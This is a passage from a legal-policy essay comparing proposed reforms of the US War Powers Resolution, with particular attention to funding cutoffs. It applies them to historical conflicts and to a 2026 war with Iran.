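- It refused to declare war, by 2 to 427.
- It split 213 to 213 on the Senate's resolution authorizing the air strikes, which therefore failed.

In May both chambers passed an emergency spending bill that paid for the campaign. The bombing went on past the 60-day limit and stopped on June 10, after 78 days.

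The votes led Rohrabacher to doubt that giving more influence to people who had "demonstrated an inability to make a decision" would improve anything. The executive branch and the courts could each interpret the votes as they liked. The Justice Department later argued that Congress had authorized the campaign by funding it, although under the 1973 law, funding a war does not count as authorization unless the funding statute says so. When Representative Tom Campbell and other members sued, a federal judge dismissed the case, partly because Congress had sent mixed messages.

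The 2014 bill would not have produced a clearer answer. The campaign lasted more than a week, so the leaders would have had to introduce a resolution of approval by April 23. If House members had voted on it as they did on April 28, it would have failed on a tie. The House could then have voted on a resolution of disapproval, which might have drawn more than the 139 votes for withdrawal because it would not have ordered anything. Since the Senate supported the air strikes, the two chambers would have formally disagreed, and the war would have continued.

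Under a default to stop, the same tie would have ended American participation at the deadline, even though the Senate had backed the strikes and more than two-thirds of the representatives voting had refused to order a withdrawal. This seems a serious objection to such a default only if members would have voted the same way under it. Of the 290 who voted against withdrawal, at most 213 could have voted for the air strikes, so at least 77 declined both to end the war and to approve it. They could do that because they expected the bombing to continue regardless. If a vote against approval had meant pulling out in the middle of a NATO campaign, some of them would probably have voted yes.

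Members can withhold their approval without taking responsibility for a withdrawal if military action continues by default. Making it stop by default forces them to choose, but only if they believe the president will obey the deadline. The 1973 deadline was already running when the House voted, and few members seem to have expected President Clinton to stop bombing when it expired. The sponsors of the 2021 bill tied their deadline to funding with this weakness in mind.

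## Ending the money automatically

Under the 1973 law, a president who ignores the 60-day deadline can keep paying for the war with money Congress has already provided. Title I of the 2021 bill would repeal that law, shorten the deadline to 20 days, and bar the government from spending money on a war that Congress had not authorized in time. At the bill's launch, Murphy called the funding change more important than the shorter deadline (Rev 2021, transcript).

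### From the first order to day 30

The basic rule of the 2021 bill is that the president needs a statute before using force. He must first send Congress a written report on the expected cost, the legal authority, the risk to Americans, and the objectives that would show the mission is complete.

If the president uses the exception for sudden attacks, because a 72-hour wait for a vote would defeat the defense, a timetable begins:

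1. Within 48 hours of giving the order, he tells Congress what he has done, why he could not wait, and whether the fighting is continuing.
2. By day 7, he sends the full report and asks for authorization, unless he certifies that the forces have left and that he does not intend to send them back.
3. On day 20 after the forces went in, he must withdraw them if Congress has not enacted an authorization.
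4. He can add up to 10 days by certifying that the troops' safety requires it, but he can use those days only to get them out.

The 20 days run from the deployment, so a president cannot postpone the cutoff by filing late. But he can wait a week before asking for authorization, which would leave Congress 13 days to pass a law.

The bill makes authorizing a war harder than necessary because it fast-tracks only resolutions of disapproval. A committee could delay a request for authorization, or 41 senators could filibuster it, until the money ran out. When funding ends automatically, opponents of a war have little need for disapproval resolutions, which the president could veto anyway. Such resolutions would be useful mainly for ending the money before day 20 or stopping a war that Congress had approved earlier.

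An authorization must define the mission, name the enemy and expire within two years. It must also require the president to return to Congress before adding an objective or another enemy. A law renewing an authorization must include a Congressional Budget Office estimate of the war's past and future costs. The bill would also repeal four older authorizations after 180 days, including the 2001 law against those responsible for the September 11 attacks. Presidents have used that law for two decades against groups it does not mention.

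Section 109 of the bill adds that funding a war does not imply consent to it, unless the funding law expressly authorizes the war and says it is intended to do so. Treaties and United Nations resolutions do not imply consent either. Vietnam shows why the sponsors wanted this rule. Congress repealed the Tonkin Gulf Resolution in 1971 but kept paying for the fighting, and judges treated the billions of dollars it provided as authorization. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Limit Military Operations* (2013) describes those cases.

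### What section 108 forbids

Section 108 bars spending on any activity by American forces that needed advance approval and did not get it. It also bars spending on an emergency response that has passed its deadline without approval, and on any activity that Congress has disapproved by law.

Under the bill, money ends after 20 days only for responses to a sudden attack. If a president starts any other war without approval, spending on it is illegal from the first day. Protect Democracy, which supports the bill, wrongly describes the 20-day limit as applying to any military action a president starts.

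This strictness creates a problem for withdrawals. The ten extra days for safe removal are available only under the emergency timetable, so a president who began any other war without approval would have no lawful money for getting troops out under fire. The same gap appears when a two-year authorization expires while troops are still fighting. Government lawyers would surely infer an exception, and few people would object, but it would be safer for Congress to write one than to leave it to presidents.

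Section 108 of the bill otherwise uses the broadest of three common formulas for barring funds that the Congressional Research Service distinguishes. The narrowest bars only the use of "funds appropriated in this act," so an agency can pay for the same activity from a different act. Adding "or any other act" prevents that. The broadest formula begins "notwithstanding any other provision of law" and also covers money that officials could otherwise transfer between accounts.

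### How a spending bar would bite

The Antideficiency Act gives a spending bar its force by making it illegal for federal officials to spend or commit more money than Congress has appropriated. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, officials also may not promise to pay before Congress has provided the money. The Congressional Research Service explains that if Congress bars all spending for a purpose, it has appropriated zero dollars for that purpose, so any payment exceeds the limit.

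*Antideficiency Act Background* lists the discipline that officials can face for breaking this law, which includes suspension without pay and dismissal. Breaking it "knowingly and willfully" is a crime. The United States Code's *Criminal penalty* (2014) sets a maximum penalty of a $5,000 fine and two years in prison. The agency must report the violation to the president and Congress. According to AcqNotes, a guide to defense purchasing, the agency must send a copy of the report the same day to the Comptroller General, who heads GAO.

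These penalties fall on people other than the president. An official has to sign the fuel contract, and a certifying officer has to confirm that each payment is legal before the government makes it and can be personally liable for an illegal one. A certifying officer who has doubts can ask the Comptroller General for a ruling first, although the executive branch does not consider itself bound by GAO's legal opinions.

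A president's order does not necessarily protect the person who obeys it from liability. During an undeclared naval war with France, Congress allowed the navy to seize American ships sailing *to* French ports. A captain acting on the president's orders seized a ship that he believed was coming *from* a French port. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court upheld an award of damages to the ship's owners because the order went beyond what Congress had allowed.

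In practice, officials have less to fear. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that anyone had ever been prosecuted under the Antideficiency Act. The Justice Department decides whether to bring charges, and in a dispute over a war it would probably also have written the opinion calling the spending lawful. An official who relied on that opinion could plausibly deny breaking the law willfully. A later administration might disagree and bring charges within the five-year limit on most federal prosecutions, but the outgoing president could pardon the official first.

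A 2014 prisoner exchange shows what auditors can do. Congress had barred spending on transfers from the prison at Guantánamo Bay unless it received 30 days' notice. The Obama administration exchanged five Taliban prisoners for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl without giving that notice. GAO found that the Defense Department had spent at least $988,400 on the transfer, in violation of the Antideficiency Act. The department answered that the notice rule was unconstitutional in those circumstances, and no official faced charges. GAO issued its opinion almost three months after the exchange. At that pace, it might not rule on a war that had passed the 20-day deadline until after the fighting had ended.

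The funding bar might do more good before a war than during one. Tess Bridgeman and Stephen Pomper, both former executive branch lawyers, argued in Just Security that a president who expects the money to stop within weeks will probably use only the force that self-defense requires. That seems likely for operations that take months to build up, but the argument is weaker for a bombing raid, which would be over before the money stopped.

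### The cutoffs Congress has enacted

Congress has used money to end or limit military operations several times, but always one conflict at a time.

**Indochina, 1973.** After Congress repealed the Tonkin Gulf Resolution, President Nixon kept bombing, and he vetoed or threatened to veto several bills that would have cut off the money. In 1973 he vetoed one that would have ended the bombing of Cambodia immediately. Just Security's *Iran, War Powers, and the Power of the Purse* (2026) describes the outcome as a compromise reached with a government shutdown approaching. Nixon signed a ban on paying for combat in Cambodia, Laos or Vietnam after August 15, and the bombing stopped that day.

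The ban worked, but it came only after American troops had left South Vietnam under a cease-fire, so it mainly ended an air campaign and kept American forces from returning to combat.

The funding ban also had unwritten exceptions. In April 1975, as South Vietnam collapsed, President Ford asked Congress to clarify whether he could use troops to evacuate Saigon. The evacuation was over before Congress finished the bill. The next month he sent marines to recapture the *Mayaguez* and ordered air strikes on the Cambodian mainland, although the ban covered combat in Cambodia and off its shores. According to the Congressional Research Service, such bans are generally understood not to cover rescues unless they clearly include them.

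In the 1980s Congress passed several versions of the Boland Amendment to limit American support for the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. The strictest version passed in October 1984. For a year it barred the CIA, the Defense Department and any other agency "involved in intelligence activities" from spending money to support military operations in Nicaragua. President Reagan could release $14 million after February 1985, but only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

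National Security Council staff took over supplying the rebels. They raised about $32 million from Saudi Arabia and additional money from private donors. They also diverted to the rebels some of the profits from secret arms sales to Iran. When the operation became public in November 1986, its defenders argued that the council's staff was not an intelligence agency and that the donations were not government funds. By then Congress had approved $100 million in new aid, so the rebels had survived the cutoff.

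An independent prosecutor charged 14 people in the Iran-Contra affair and won 11 convictions, mostly for offenses such as lying to Congress, withholding information from it or obstructing investigations. Appeals courts threw out two of the convictions, and President George H.W. Bush pardoned six people in 1992. No court convicted anyone of violating the Boland Amendment, which carried no criminal penalty.

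After 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu, Somalia, in October 1993, President Clinton announced that American forces would leave the country by March 31, 1994. In November Congress wrote the same date into the annual defense spending law, with an exception for a limited number of troops protecting American diplomats and citizens. Nearly all the troops left on time. A second law barred money for a "continuous presence" in Somalia after September 1994, except to protect American personnel. That wording allowed marines to return briefly in 1995 to cover the United Nations' departure.

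In 2007 Congress failed to impose an end date that the president opposed. It attached a deadline for ending some operations in Iraq to a war funding bill, which President George W. Bush vetoed. Congress could not override the veto and then passed the funding without a timetable.

In Indochina and Somalia, presidents obeyed cutoffs whose dates they had accepted. Reagan signed the Boland ban as part of a bill that funded much of the government, and his staff evaded it. No cutoff has taken effect during a war that a president was determined to continue, so these cases give limited support to the idea that a president would obey one.

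### Why a standing rule is different

Congress has to pass a funding cutoff for a specific conflict while the fighting is going on, and the president can veto it, which gives him a large say over its date and exceptions. A ban in an annual spending law also normally expires at the end of the fiscal year unless its wording makes it permanent.

A standing rule such as section 108 needs to survive a veto only once, perhaps in peacetime, and would then apply to every later war without another vote. The disadvantage is that its drafters cannot foresee those wars, so section 108 has to treat a failed invasion and a successful rescue the same way. By contrast, Congress knew what the troops were doing when it passed the 1994 laws on Somalia and on a relief mission in Rwanda, so each law let forces stay or act to protect American lives.

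A majority of either chamber of Congress can also refuse to pass a new funding bill, which leaves the president nothing to veto. But the military starts a war with money and weapons already provided under earlier laws, and the president has some power to move funds between accounts. Refusing new funds therefore works slowly, and mainly against long or expensive wars.

Earlier bills also proposed standing cutoffs. The U.S. Senate's *Use of Force Act*, a replacement bill that Joe Biden introduced in 1998, had sections on consultation, funding limits and judicial review. In March 2021, four months before the Senate sponsors' bill, Representative Brad Sherman proposed a much shorter one. The U.S. House of Representatives' *War Powers Act Enforcement Act* (2021) would have barred the use of federal money in violation of the 1973 law. It might have been easier to pass, but presidents could still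 have argued that an operation did not involve hostilities.

### Ways around the cutoff

A president could most easily get around section 108 by describing every operation as a response to an immediate threat. Spending on an unapproved war of choice is illegal at once, but an emergency response gets 20 days, which is long enough for many air campaigns. His own lawyers would decide which it was, and they could time the decision to suit him. Talking Points Memo's *For Trump, Emergency Cash from Congress Means Approval for More War* quotes Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, as saying that the Trump administration declared just days before the 60-day clock ran out that the Caribbean boat strikes were not hostilities.

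The president could also withdraw forces and later send them back. If he certifies by day 7 that the forces have left and that he does not intend to return them, he need not request authorization. If he changes his mind a month later, his lawyers could claim that a new emergency allows another 20 days. That claim is harder to argue because the bill's definition of hostilities covers intermittent force, but the certification depends only on what he intended when he signed it.

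Much of the money for a short operation has also been spent by the time it begins. The government pays pilots whether or not they are at war, and it may have bought a missile years before anyone fires it. Section 108 forbids new spending and new commitments, so firing that missile might not violate it. The section would still apply to extra fuel, transport, combat pay and replacement weapons, if auditors could separate those costs from the general accounts that also fund training and patrols. GAO was able to separate the costs of the Bergdahl exchange, but that was a single transfer of five men.

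Emergency supply laws might offer another way around the cutoff. The Feed and Forage Act lets the Defense Department sign contracts for food, clothing, fuel, transport, housing and medical supplies before Congress has appropriated the money. It does not cover weapons, and the department cannot pay the suppliers until Congress provides the funds. Section 108 overrides other laws, but it bars only the use of "funds," and a president's lawyers could argue that a contract signed before any funds exist does not use them. Congress would then receive the bills for a war it had not approved. Drafters could prevent this by naming the Act in the text.

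Iran-Contra suggests that a funding cutoff may also need to cover money from outside the government. Section 108 closes one of the gaps in the Boland Amendment by covering military and paramilitary personnel working for or under the direction of any agency. Whether it covers gifts is less clear, because the bar applies to funds "made available under any law," and a foreign king's deposit in a private bank account might not qualify. Other rules also restrict outside money. Agencies generally may not add it to what Congress has given them. A 1990 law lets foreign governments contribute to American defense, but the Defense Department cannot spend the gifts until Congress appropriates them. *Public Functions and Private Resources* (2026) argues more broadly that private resources cannot replace appropriations for the most important executive functions.

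Finally, Congress may undo the cutoff by accident. The 1973 law bars inferring consent to a war from funding. Executive Functions' *The Stakes in the Coming Fight Over Appropriations for the Iran War* explains that the Justice Department reasoned this rule could not stop a later Congress from authorizing a war through a spending law if it clearly intended to, and found that intent in the emergency money for Kosovo. Section 109 closely follows the 1973 rule, so the same argument could be made against it. The principle is correct, since no Congress can bind its successors. In practice, members who wanted to supply troops without approving a war would have to say so in every funding bill.

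### The commander in chief and the power of the purse

Presidents object that because the Constitution makes them commander in chief, Congress cannot use money to take over a commander's decisions. In his 2007 veto message, Bush complained that Congress was using conditions on Iraq funding to try to "direct the conduct of operations of war." Clinton made a similar complaint in the 1990s about limits on the use of forces in Bosnia.

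Even most advocates of presidential power accept that Congress can end a war by cutting off all its funding. Some of them object only to partial restrictions, such as funding an air campaign but not ground troops. They argue that Congress may refuse to fund a war, but that if it does fund one, it cannot attach conditions about how to fight. On this view, section 108 is safer than the limits Bush vetoed, because it cuts off all money for an unauthorized war.

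The reply based on Congress's power of the purse starts with the rule that no money may leave the Treasury unless Congress has appropriated it. *Funding Restrictions and Separation of Powers* (2018) distinguishes powers the president can exercise personally from those that require resources. Congress may not use funding to control personal decisions such as vetoing a bill or pardoning a prisoner. But a president can fight a war only with the forces and supplies that Congress provides, so Congress has almost complete authority to restrict their use.

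This reply also weakens Nixon's objection that congressional silence should not end a president's power to fight. The Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, so if Congress did nothing, the army would eventually run out of money, as the framers intended. Presidents can still argue that letting the whole army's funding lapse differs from forbidding a funded army to fight one enemy. But early Congresses sometimes raised troops for a specific purpose, and it would be strange if Congress could abolish a regiment but not decide which wars it may fight.

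The cutoff is most vulnerable if an enemy is still attacking when the deadline passes. In the *Prize Cases* (1863), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that a president must resist an attack without waiting for Congress. If missiles were still landing on an American base on day 31 and the two chambers had deadlocked, section 108 would forbid the president to pay for shooting them down. Most judges would probably find a way to avoid that result. Just Security has suggested that any cutoff aimed at the Iran war should exempt intercepting incoming attacks, and the same exemption would remove the strongest objection to section 108.

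According to the Congressional Research Service, as of 2013 no court had struck down a statute for intruding on the commander in chief's authority, while courts had rejected several presidential claims of power to act against a statute. This record supports Congress's legal position but is less helpful in a crisis, because presidents have sometimes treated spending limits as advice or read them narrowly to avoid a conflict with their own view of the Constitution. Courts have seldom settled the resulting disputes. Every final ruling in a suit by members of Congress over a war had dismissed the case without deciding whether the war was legal.

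### Enforcement in the House bill

McGovern and Meijer tried to get around that obstacle. Their bill, according to the text from Rep. Jim McGovern's office, amends the 1973 law instead of repealing it. It has the same 20-day period and 10-day extension as the Senate bill and nearly the same bar on spending, but adds several provisions.

One provision allows defensive force for up to six months to end a deployment after its authorization expires. This fills part of the gap in section 108, but it does not cover troops in a war that Congress never approved.

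Another gives authorizations a fast track in both chambers, which is badly needed if funding stops by default, but the timing does not quite work. A committee may hold the measure for ten days when its chamber is in session, and House members must normally wait until the third session day after that to call it up. If a president waited until day 7 to make his request, and members introduced the measure that day, the House could not force it to the floor before day 20, even if it met every day. Members could avoid this by introducing their own authorization as soon as the fighting began, or a drafter could shorten the committee's time to three days.

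The most ambitious addition would let the House or the Senate vote to sue in its own name if an official, including the president, violated the law. Neither chamber would need the agreement of the other or the president. The measure authorizing the suit would get a fast track, so the chamber's leaders could not easily block it. A panel of three judges in Washington would hear the case within 30 days, and any appeal would go straight to the Supreme Court.

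Dayton and Newland (2021), in *Enforcement Provisions in New National Security Reforms Packages*, explain why such a suit might succeed where earlier ones failed. Courts have often held that individual members of Congress cannot sue over an injury to the whole institution, but federal courts in Washington have been more willing to hear a suit that a chamber has voted to bring. A president who spent money despite the bar would also injure the chamber's power over appropriations, which is a more concrete complaint than being ignored.

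Dayton and Newland expect the executive branch to rely on a 2019 case in which the Supreme Court refused to let one chamber of Virginia's legislature defend a state law alone. They think that ruling depended on Virginia's statutes, which gave the job to the state's attorney general. They are confident that the House bill would survive, perhaps too confident given how rarely judges have agreed to rule on a war. But judges have often dismissed such suits because Congress had not used its own powers to stop the war. That reason would be much harder to give after a broken deadline, an explicit ban on spending and a vote to sue.

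Dayton and Newland also identify two weaknesses. The first is that a chamber's lawyers answer in effect to its leader, who might oppose the suit. In 2019 and 2020 the Senate passed two war powers resolutions against the wishes of majority leader Mitch McConnell, whose appointee would have run any case that followed. Dayton and Newland suggest letting the member who wrote the resolution manage the suit instead. The second weakness is that a partisan chief judge could pick the three-judge panel, so they would choose the judges at random.

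Even this accelerated schedule is slow for a short war. If a chamber sued the day after a 20-day deadline passed, the hearing could take place as late as day 51. The losing side would then have 30 days from the ruling to file its main appeal papers, which could put that filing deadline at day 81 or later. The trial judges could order a halt in the meantime, but if the Supreme Court suspended their order, a campaign as long as the 78-day air war over Kosovo could end before the justices received those papers.

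## The 2026 Iran war under each design

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran without authorization from Congress. Executive Functions' *Trump's Interpretation of the War Powers Resolution Is Wrong But Not Crazy* ranks the war as the largest and most consequential American military action since Korea that Congress had not approved. The first round of bombing lasted 38 days, longer than the 20-day cutoff in the 2021 bill and the 30-day deadline in the 2008 draft and the 2014 bill, so the war tests these proposals more fully than the brief strikes of June 2025 did.

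### Briefings and the first report

Secretary of State Marco Rubio briefed the Gang of Eight for an hour on Tuesday, February 24. He called its members on Friday night, shortly before the attack, and reached seven. According to Michigan Public's *Iran strikes were launched without approval from Congress, deeply dividing lawmakers* (2026), the Armed Services Committees heard only after the strikes had begun.

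According to the news site Hvylya, which relayed a *New York Times* report, Rubio used the Tuesday briefing to discuss the intelligence, the possible timing and a deal that could still avert the strikes. He reportedly did not mention that the administration was also considering an attack on Iran's leaders, which may have been the most important fact. The first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

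Trump reported to Congress on March 2. He cited his constitutional powers as commander in chief and said the strikes were meant to protect American forces and territory, keep the Strait of Hormuz open to shipping, and defend allies including Israel. He wrote that it was "not possible at this time to know the full scope and duration" of the operations (War Powers Resolution Reporting Project, New York University, *Report 20260302A*, 2026). He did not explain why he had acted without prior authorization (Manes, *White House Submits Iran War Powers Report to Congress*, 2026).

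### Day 60 and after

Trump reported to Congress on March 2, so the 1973 law's 60-day limit ended on May 1. He had ordered a two-week ceasefire on April 7 and then extended it. On May 1, Trump (2026) wrote to Congress that American and Iranian forces had not exchanged fire since April 7 and that the hostilities that began in February "have terminated." He did not claim the 30 extra days that the law allows for a safe withdrawal.

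Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had previewed the argument a day earlier, telling senators that the clock could "pause or stop" during a ceasefire, according to Axios' *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026). Katherine Yon Ebright, a war powers specialist at the Brennan Center, told Fortune (2026) that nothing in the law's text or design suggests that it can.

Executive Functions is more forgiving of the theory but reaches the same result. A real peace followed by a drawdown would have satisfied the law, but this ceasefire did not, because the clock also runs while hostilities are clearly imminent. The US Navy had been blockading Iranian ports since April 13, and on April 19 an American warship disabled an Iranian ship by firing into its engine room.

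The letter did give February 28 as the start of hostilities, an admission that presidents of both parties have usually avoided. Tess Bridgeman, a former National Security Council lawyer, made this point at a session for congressional staff, which Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* (2026) summarizes.

Fighting resumed within days. On May 4 the United States began Project Freedom, an operation with 15,000 service members to help merchant ships through the Strait of Hormuz. Iran attacked American forces more than ten times in the first two days, according to Anderson. Trump suspended the operation on May 6. The next day American aircraft struck the port of Qeshm and the city of Bandar Abbas. An official told Axios that the strikes did not restart the war (*Trump upends Democrats' strategy on Iran war powers*, 2026).

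By late July, Trump had declared the ceasefire over, reimposed the blockade and resumed bombing. According to Just Security, the administration seemed to regard this as a new set of hostilities with a new clock. Even a clock that started in July would have run out by early October. The administration was still pursuing the war on November 24, when *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* (Anderson 2026) reviewed what Congress could do next.

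An introduction on Just Security's *Operation Epic Fury/Operation Roaring Lion* page put the war's cost at around $2 billion a day. The administration asked Congress for supplemental money, which gave Congress a chance to add a ban on further fighting. Senate opponents of the war also blocked a floor vote on the annual defense policy bill.

### The votes in Congress

Before May 19, the Senate had rejected seven joint resolutions to end the war and the House had rejected two concurrent ones, mostly by narrow, party-line votes. One of the House votes was a tie. Anderson attributes the shift that followed to the war's growing unpopularity, its continuation past day 60, and Republican incumbents' primary defeats to Trump-backed challengers.

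| Date | Chamber | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 19 | Senate | Joint resolution, S.J. Res. 185 | 50–47 to take it out of committee |
| June 3 | House | Concurrent resolution, H. Con. Res. 86 | Passed, 215–208 |
| June 23 | Senate | H. Con. Res. 86 | Passed, 50–48 |
| June 24 | Senate | Parallel measure from Tim Kaine | Failed, 47–50, with one senator voting "present" |
| July 23 | House | Concurrent resolution, H. Con. Res. 89 | Passed, 214–208 |
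| July 23 | Senate | War powers measure | Failed, 47–49 |
| July 30 | Senate | War powers measure | Failed, 49–50 |
| November | Senate | War powers measure | Rejected |

Healy (2026) gives the June Senate tallies in *The Senate's Failure To Rein in Trump on Iran*, and *Is Congress Now Irrelevant on Issues of War and Peace?* (2026) gives the July ones. Senators usually use joint resolutions for these votes, so the four measures they rejected from June 24 onward were presumably joint resolutions, which would have bound Trump if Congress had passed them over his veto. The two House measures were concurrent resolutions, which could not bind him on the conventional reading of *Chadha*.

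H. Con. Res. 86 still got further than any earlier concurrent resolution to withdraw forces. The House had passed three, in 1993, 2014 and 2020, and all of them stopped in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, two apparently because they used a different verb from the law's "remove." The 2026 resolution followed the law's wording closely. It also exempted forces needed to defend the United States or its partners from imminent attack. Trump refused to withdraw, and the exemption left him some room to argue even if he had accepted that the resolution bound him.

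Just Security argues that the resolution put Trump at the lowest point on Justice Jackson's scale of presidential power, because he was defying the express will of Congress. The next day, Kaine's measure failed in the Senate after Trump berated the Republican defectors over lunch, Bill Cassidy switched sides, and Rand Paul voted "present". That vote did not undo the resolution, but a judge who wanted to avoid the case could say Congress had sent a mixed message, as one did in a case over Kosovo.

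In July the House approved another resolution to limit Trump's war powers. CBS News' *House again rebukes Trump on Iran, approving resolution to limit war powers* (2026) reports that four Republicans joined the Democrats in supporting it, and that it also mentioned ground troops used for combat or occupation. The Senate rejected a separate measure hours later.

### The war day by day

The table counts February 28 as day 0. From day 3 on, the last column assumes Trump used the 2021 bill's exception for sudden attacks. Without that exception, spending on the war would have been illegal from the start.

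| Day | What happened | 2008 draft | 2014 bill | 2021 bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Feb. 28) | Bombing begins; Rubio has reached seven of the Gang of Eight | Consult the 20-member committee first, unless secrecy or an emergency prevents it | Same, with a classified written report | Report to Congress and obtain a statute naming Iran first |
| 3 (March 3) | Trump has reported, on day 2 | Last day for delayed consultation | Last day for delayed consultation and report | Emergency notice already due, on day 2 |
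| 7 (March 7) | Bombing continues; no request for authorization | Exceptions end if fighting goes on | Exceptions can continue | Full report and request for authorization due |
| 20 (March 20) | Bombing continues | No new duty | No new duty | Withdrawal due; funding ends, apart from up to 10 days for safe removal |
| 30 (March 30) | Bombing continues | Resolution of approval due; last vote between days 42 and 54 | Resolution of approval due; no date for a vote | Last day of any extension |
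| 60 (April 29) | Ceasefire and blockade; the 1973 deadline falls two days later | War may continue unless Congress forbids it by law | Same; consultation due at least every two months | Funding barred for at least 30 days |

### Consultation on days 0 and 3

Trump might have argued on day 0 that the 2008 draft and the 2014 bill did not yet apply, because he could not say whether the fighting would last more than a week. *Rubio to Brief 'Gang of Eight' Monday on Iran* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes him announcing the start of "major combat operations", which would have made that argument awkward. After March 7, how long he expected the fighting to last would no longer have mattered.

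If the 2014 bill did apply, the administration came fairly close to meeting the bill's consultation rules. Rubio had spoken to eight of the 20 committee members in the week before the war, and he briefed the Gang of Eight again on March 2. One more meeting could have included the other 12.

A wider meeting on February 24 would have let more people object, but none of them could have stopped the attack. The written report might have been more useful, because Trump would have had to state his objectives, and an honest statement would have disclosed the plan to strike Iran's leaders that Rubio reportedly left out. But Trump could have claimed secrecy and delivered the report on March 3, three days after Khamenei's death.

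The 2014 bill might not have applied, because it exempts actions to prevent imminent attacks on American forces abroad, and Trump said he was eliminating "imminent threats." Senator Mark Warner, who had received Rubio's warning, denied that there was an imminent threat and called the attack "a war of choice" in a 2026 statement. Under the 2008 draft, the conversion rule would have ended the exception after a week, whether or not the threat was imminent. The 2014 bill lacks that rule, so Trump could have kept claiming the exception and denied that he owed Congress a report or a vote.

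### The vote due after day 30

If he had not claimed it, the Speaker and the Senate majority leader would have had to introduce a resolution of approval by March 30. If the committees did nothing, the resolution would have been ready for the floor on April 6, the day before the ceasefire. Under the 2008 draft's slower timetable, the last vote would have come between April 11 and April 23, when members could have said that the war was over and the question moot.

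Congress might well have approved the war. Republicans led both chambers and defeated withdrawal measures all spring. If they had passed the 2014 bill's open-ended resolution, Trump would have gained a statutory authorization that he never actually obtained, and he could have cited it when he resumed bombing in July.

Other members might have refused to vote for the war, because voting for an unpopular war is harder than voting against a withdrawal. Reason's *How Democrats can stop the Iran War now* (2026) describes this as the first American war to start without majority support since mass polling began. But CBS News' *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"* reports that some Republicans were drafting their own authorization by the time the 60 days ended.

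A defeat for the resolution would have put Congress on record against the war in April instead of June, but it would not have ended the war. To do that, opponents would have needed to override a veto, and the most votes they got all year were 50 in the Senate and 215 in the House.

The 2014 bill could have left the war's opponents worse off in June. If the House had approved the war in April, its members would have had no fast track for a withdrawal measure, and Republican leaders could have kept H. Con. Res. 86 off the floor. In May, those leaders did postpone a vote on a concurrent resolution, apparently because they expected to lose.

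### The cutoff on day 20

The 2021 bill would have changed the president's position most, because he would have needed Congress to approve the war and his opponents would not have needed votes to stop it. The change would have begun before the first strike. Rubio briefed the Gang of Eight more than 72 hours before the bombing started, so the administration would have struggled to show that it could not wait the 72 hours the bill allows Congress for a vote. It could have argued more persuasively that a public debate would sacrifice surprise, but the bill has no exception for that.

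If Trump had used the emergency exception anyway, funding would have ended on March 20, 18 days before the ceasefire. At $2 billion a day, the war cost about $36 billion over those 18 days, though some of that was the value of weapons the military already owned. To continue the war, he would have needed a majority of the House and, because the 2021 bill does not fast-track authorizations, 60 senators to end a filibuster. The narrow Senate votes that spring imply that opponents already had the 41 votes they needed to block him.

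Trump's supporters could fairly object that a minority of senators would have ended the war in March, when majorities in both chambers were still voting against a withdrawal. The result in July would have been easier to defend, since by then the House had twice voted against the war and the Senate was almost evenly split.

### The administration's arguments under each text

The argument in the May 1 letter worked only because the ceasefire came before the deadline. Under a 20-day limit, the ceasefire would have come too late, however "hostilities" is defined. Neither the 2008 draft nor the 2014 bill requires a president to stop fighting by a deadline, so Trump would have had no reason to make the argument under either.

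A second argument, that the renewed bombing was a new war, would have helped the president under those two texts by giving him another week before the law applied and another 30 days before leaders had to introduce a resolution. Under the 2021 bill it would have hurt him, because a new war needs a new statute before it starts. He could have avoided that requirement only by presenting the bombing as a response to a sudden attack, which would have been difficult after he had announced that the ceasefire was over.

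The administration stressed self-defense in Project Freedom. Rubio said there would be no shooting "unless we're shot at first." Brian Finucane, who spoke at the Brookings session, traced the theory to a 1980 Justice Department opinion suggesting that strictly defensive action may not "introduce" forces into hostilities. The 2021 bill leaves little room for that theory because it covers force used against American troops and deployments that will more likely than not lead to fighting. But the 2008 draft and the 2014 bill would probably have exempted Project Freedom as an action to repel attacks on forces abroad.

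The blockade fits none of the exceptions well. Finucane noted that the justices in the *Prize Cases* regarded blockading ports as waging war. The shots fired on April 19 would by themselves have met the 2021 bill's definition of hostilities. Under the one-week test, a blockade in which ships mostly turn back without a fight might not count as combat.

In April the State Department added that the United States had acted partly at the "request of and in collective self-defense of its Israeli ally", according to Jewish Insider's *Trump administration memo details legal case for Iran war, cites Israeli request* (2026). None of the three texts exempts the defense of an ally, so this justification would not have helped the president under any of them.

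No statute could have settled Trump's broadest claim. On May 1 he told reporters "I don't think it's constitutional" for Congress to demand an authorization debate under the 1973 law, as Semafor's *Trump seeks to deflate Iran authorization push* (2026) reported. He left that claim out of his letter, perhaps because a looser reading of "hostilities" already gave him what he wanted. Under the 2021 bill he would have had fewer such readings and more reason to reject the law outright. If he had done so, the dispute would have passed to the officials who sign the payments, and possibly to a court.

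### The limits of one case

These comparisons hold everyone's behavior fixed, but a different law would have changed it. A president facing a 20-day limit might have planned a shorter campaign, declared a ceasefire on March 19, or asked for a vote in February while his party was united. Some of the Republicans who voted against withdrawal in March might have voted to authorize the war if the alternative was to abandon it. The comparisons also reflect one political setting, an unpopular war fought mostly from the air and sea while the president's party led both chambers. A war that began with an attack on an American city would strain the 2021 bill much more and the other two much less.

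The evidence is firmer on two narrower points. The administration held briefings much like those the 2014 bill would require, but they led to no vote and, as far as anyone has reported, no change of plan. Both chambers later voted to end the war, but the war continued.

### What lawyers concluded about reform

The war persuaded two former executive branch lawyers writing in Just Security that even 20 days is too long. They used the New York University database to examine nearly 40 reports in which presidents described hostilities as responses to threats, protection of Americans or rescues. In 30 cases the operation ended within one or two days, before the report was due. Congress declared war the day after Pearl Harbor and authorized force three days after the September 11 attacks. The lawyers conclude that less than a week would be enough for genuine self-defense.

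The figures show that a short limit would interrupt few rescues. The two wartime votes are weaker support for such a limit, because Congress was nearly unanimous both times. If an attack left Congress divided, a one-week limit without a fast track for authorizations would let a minority of senators end the defense by blocking authorization.

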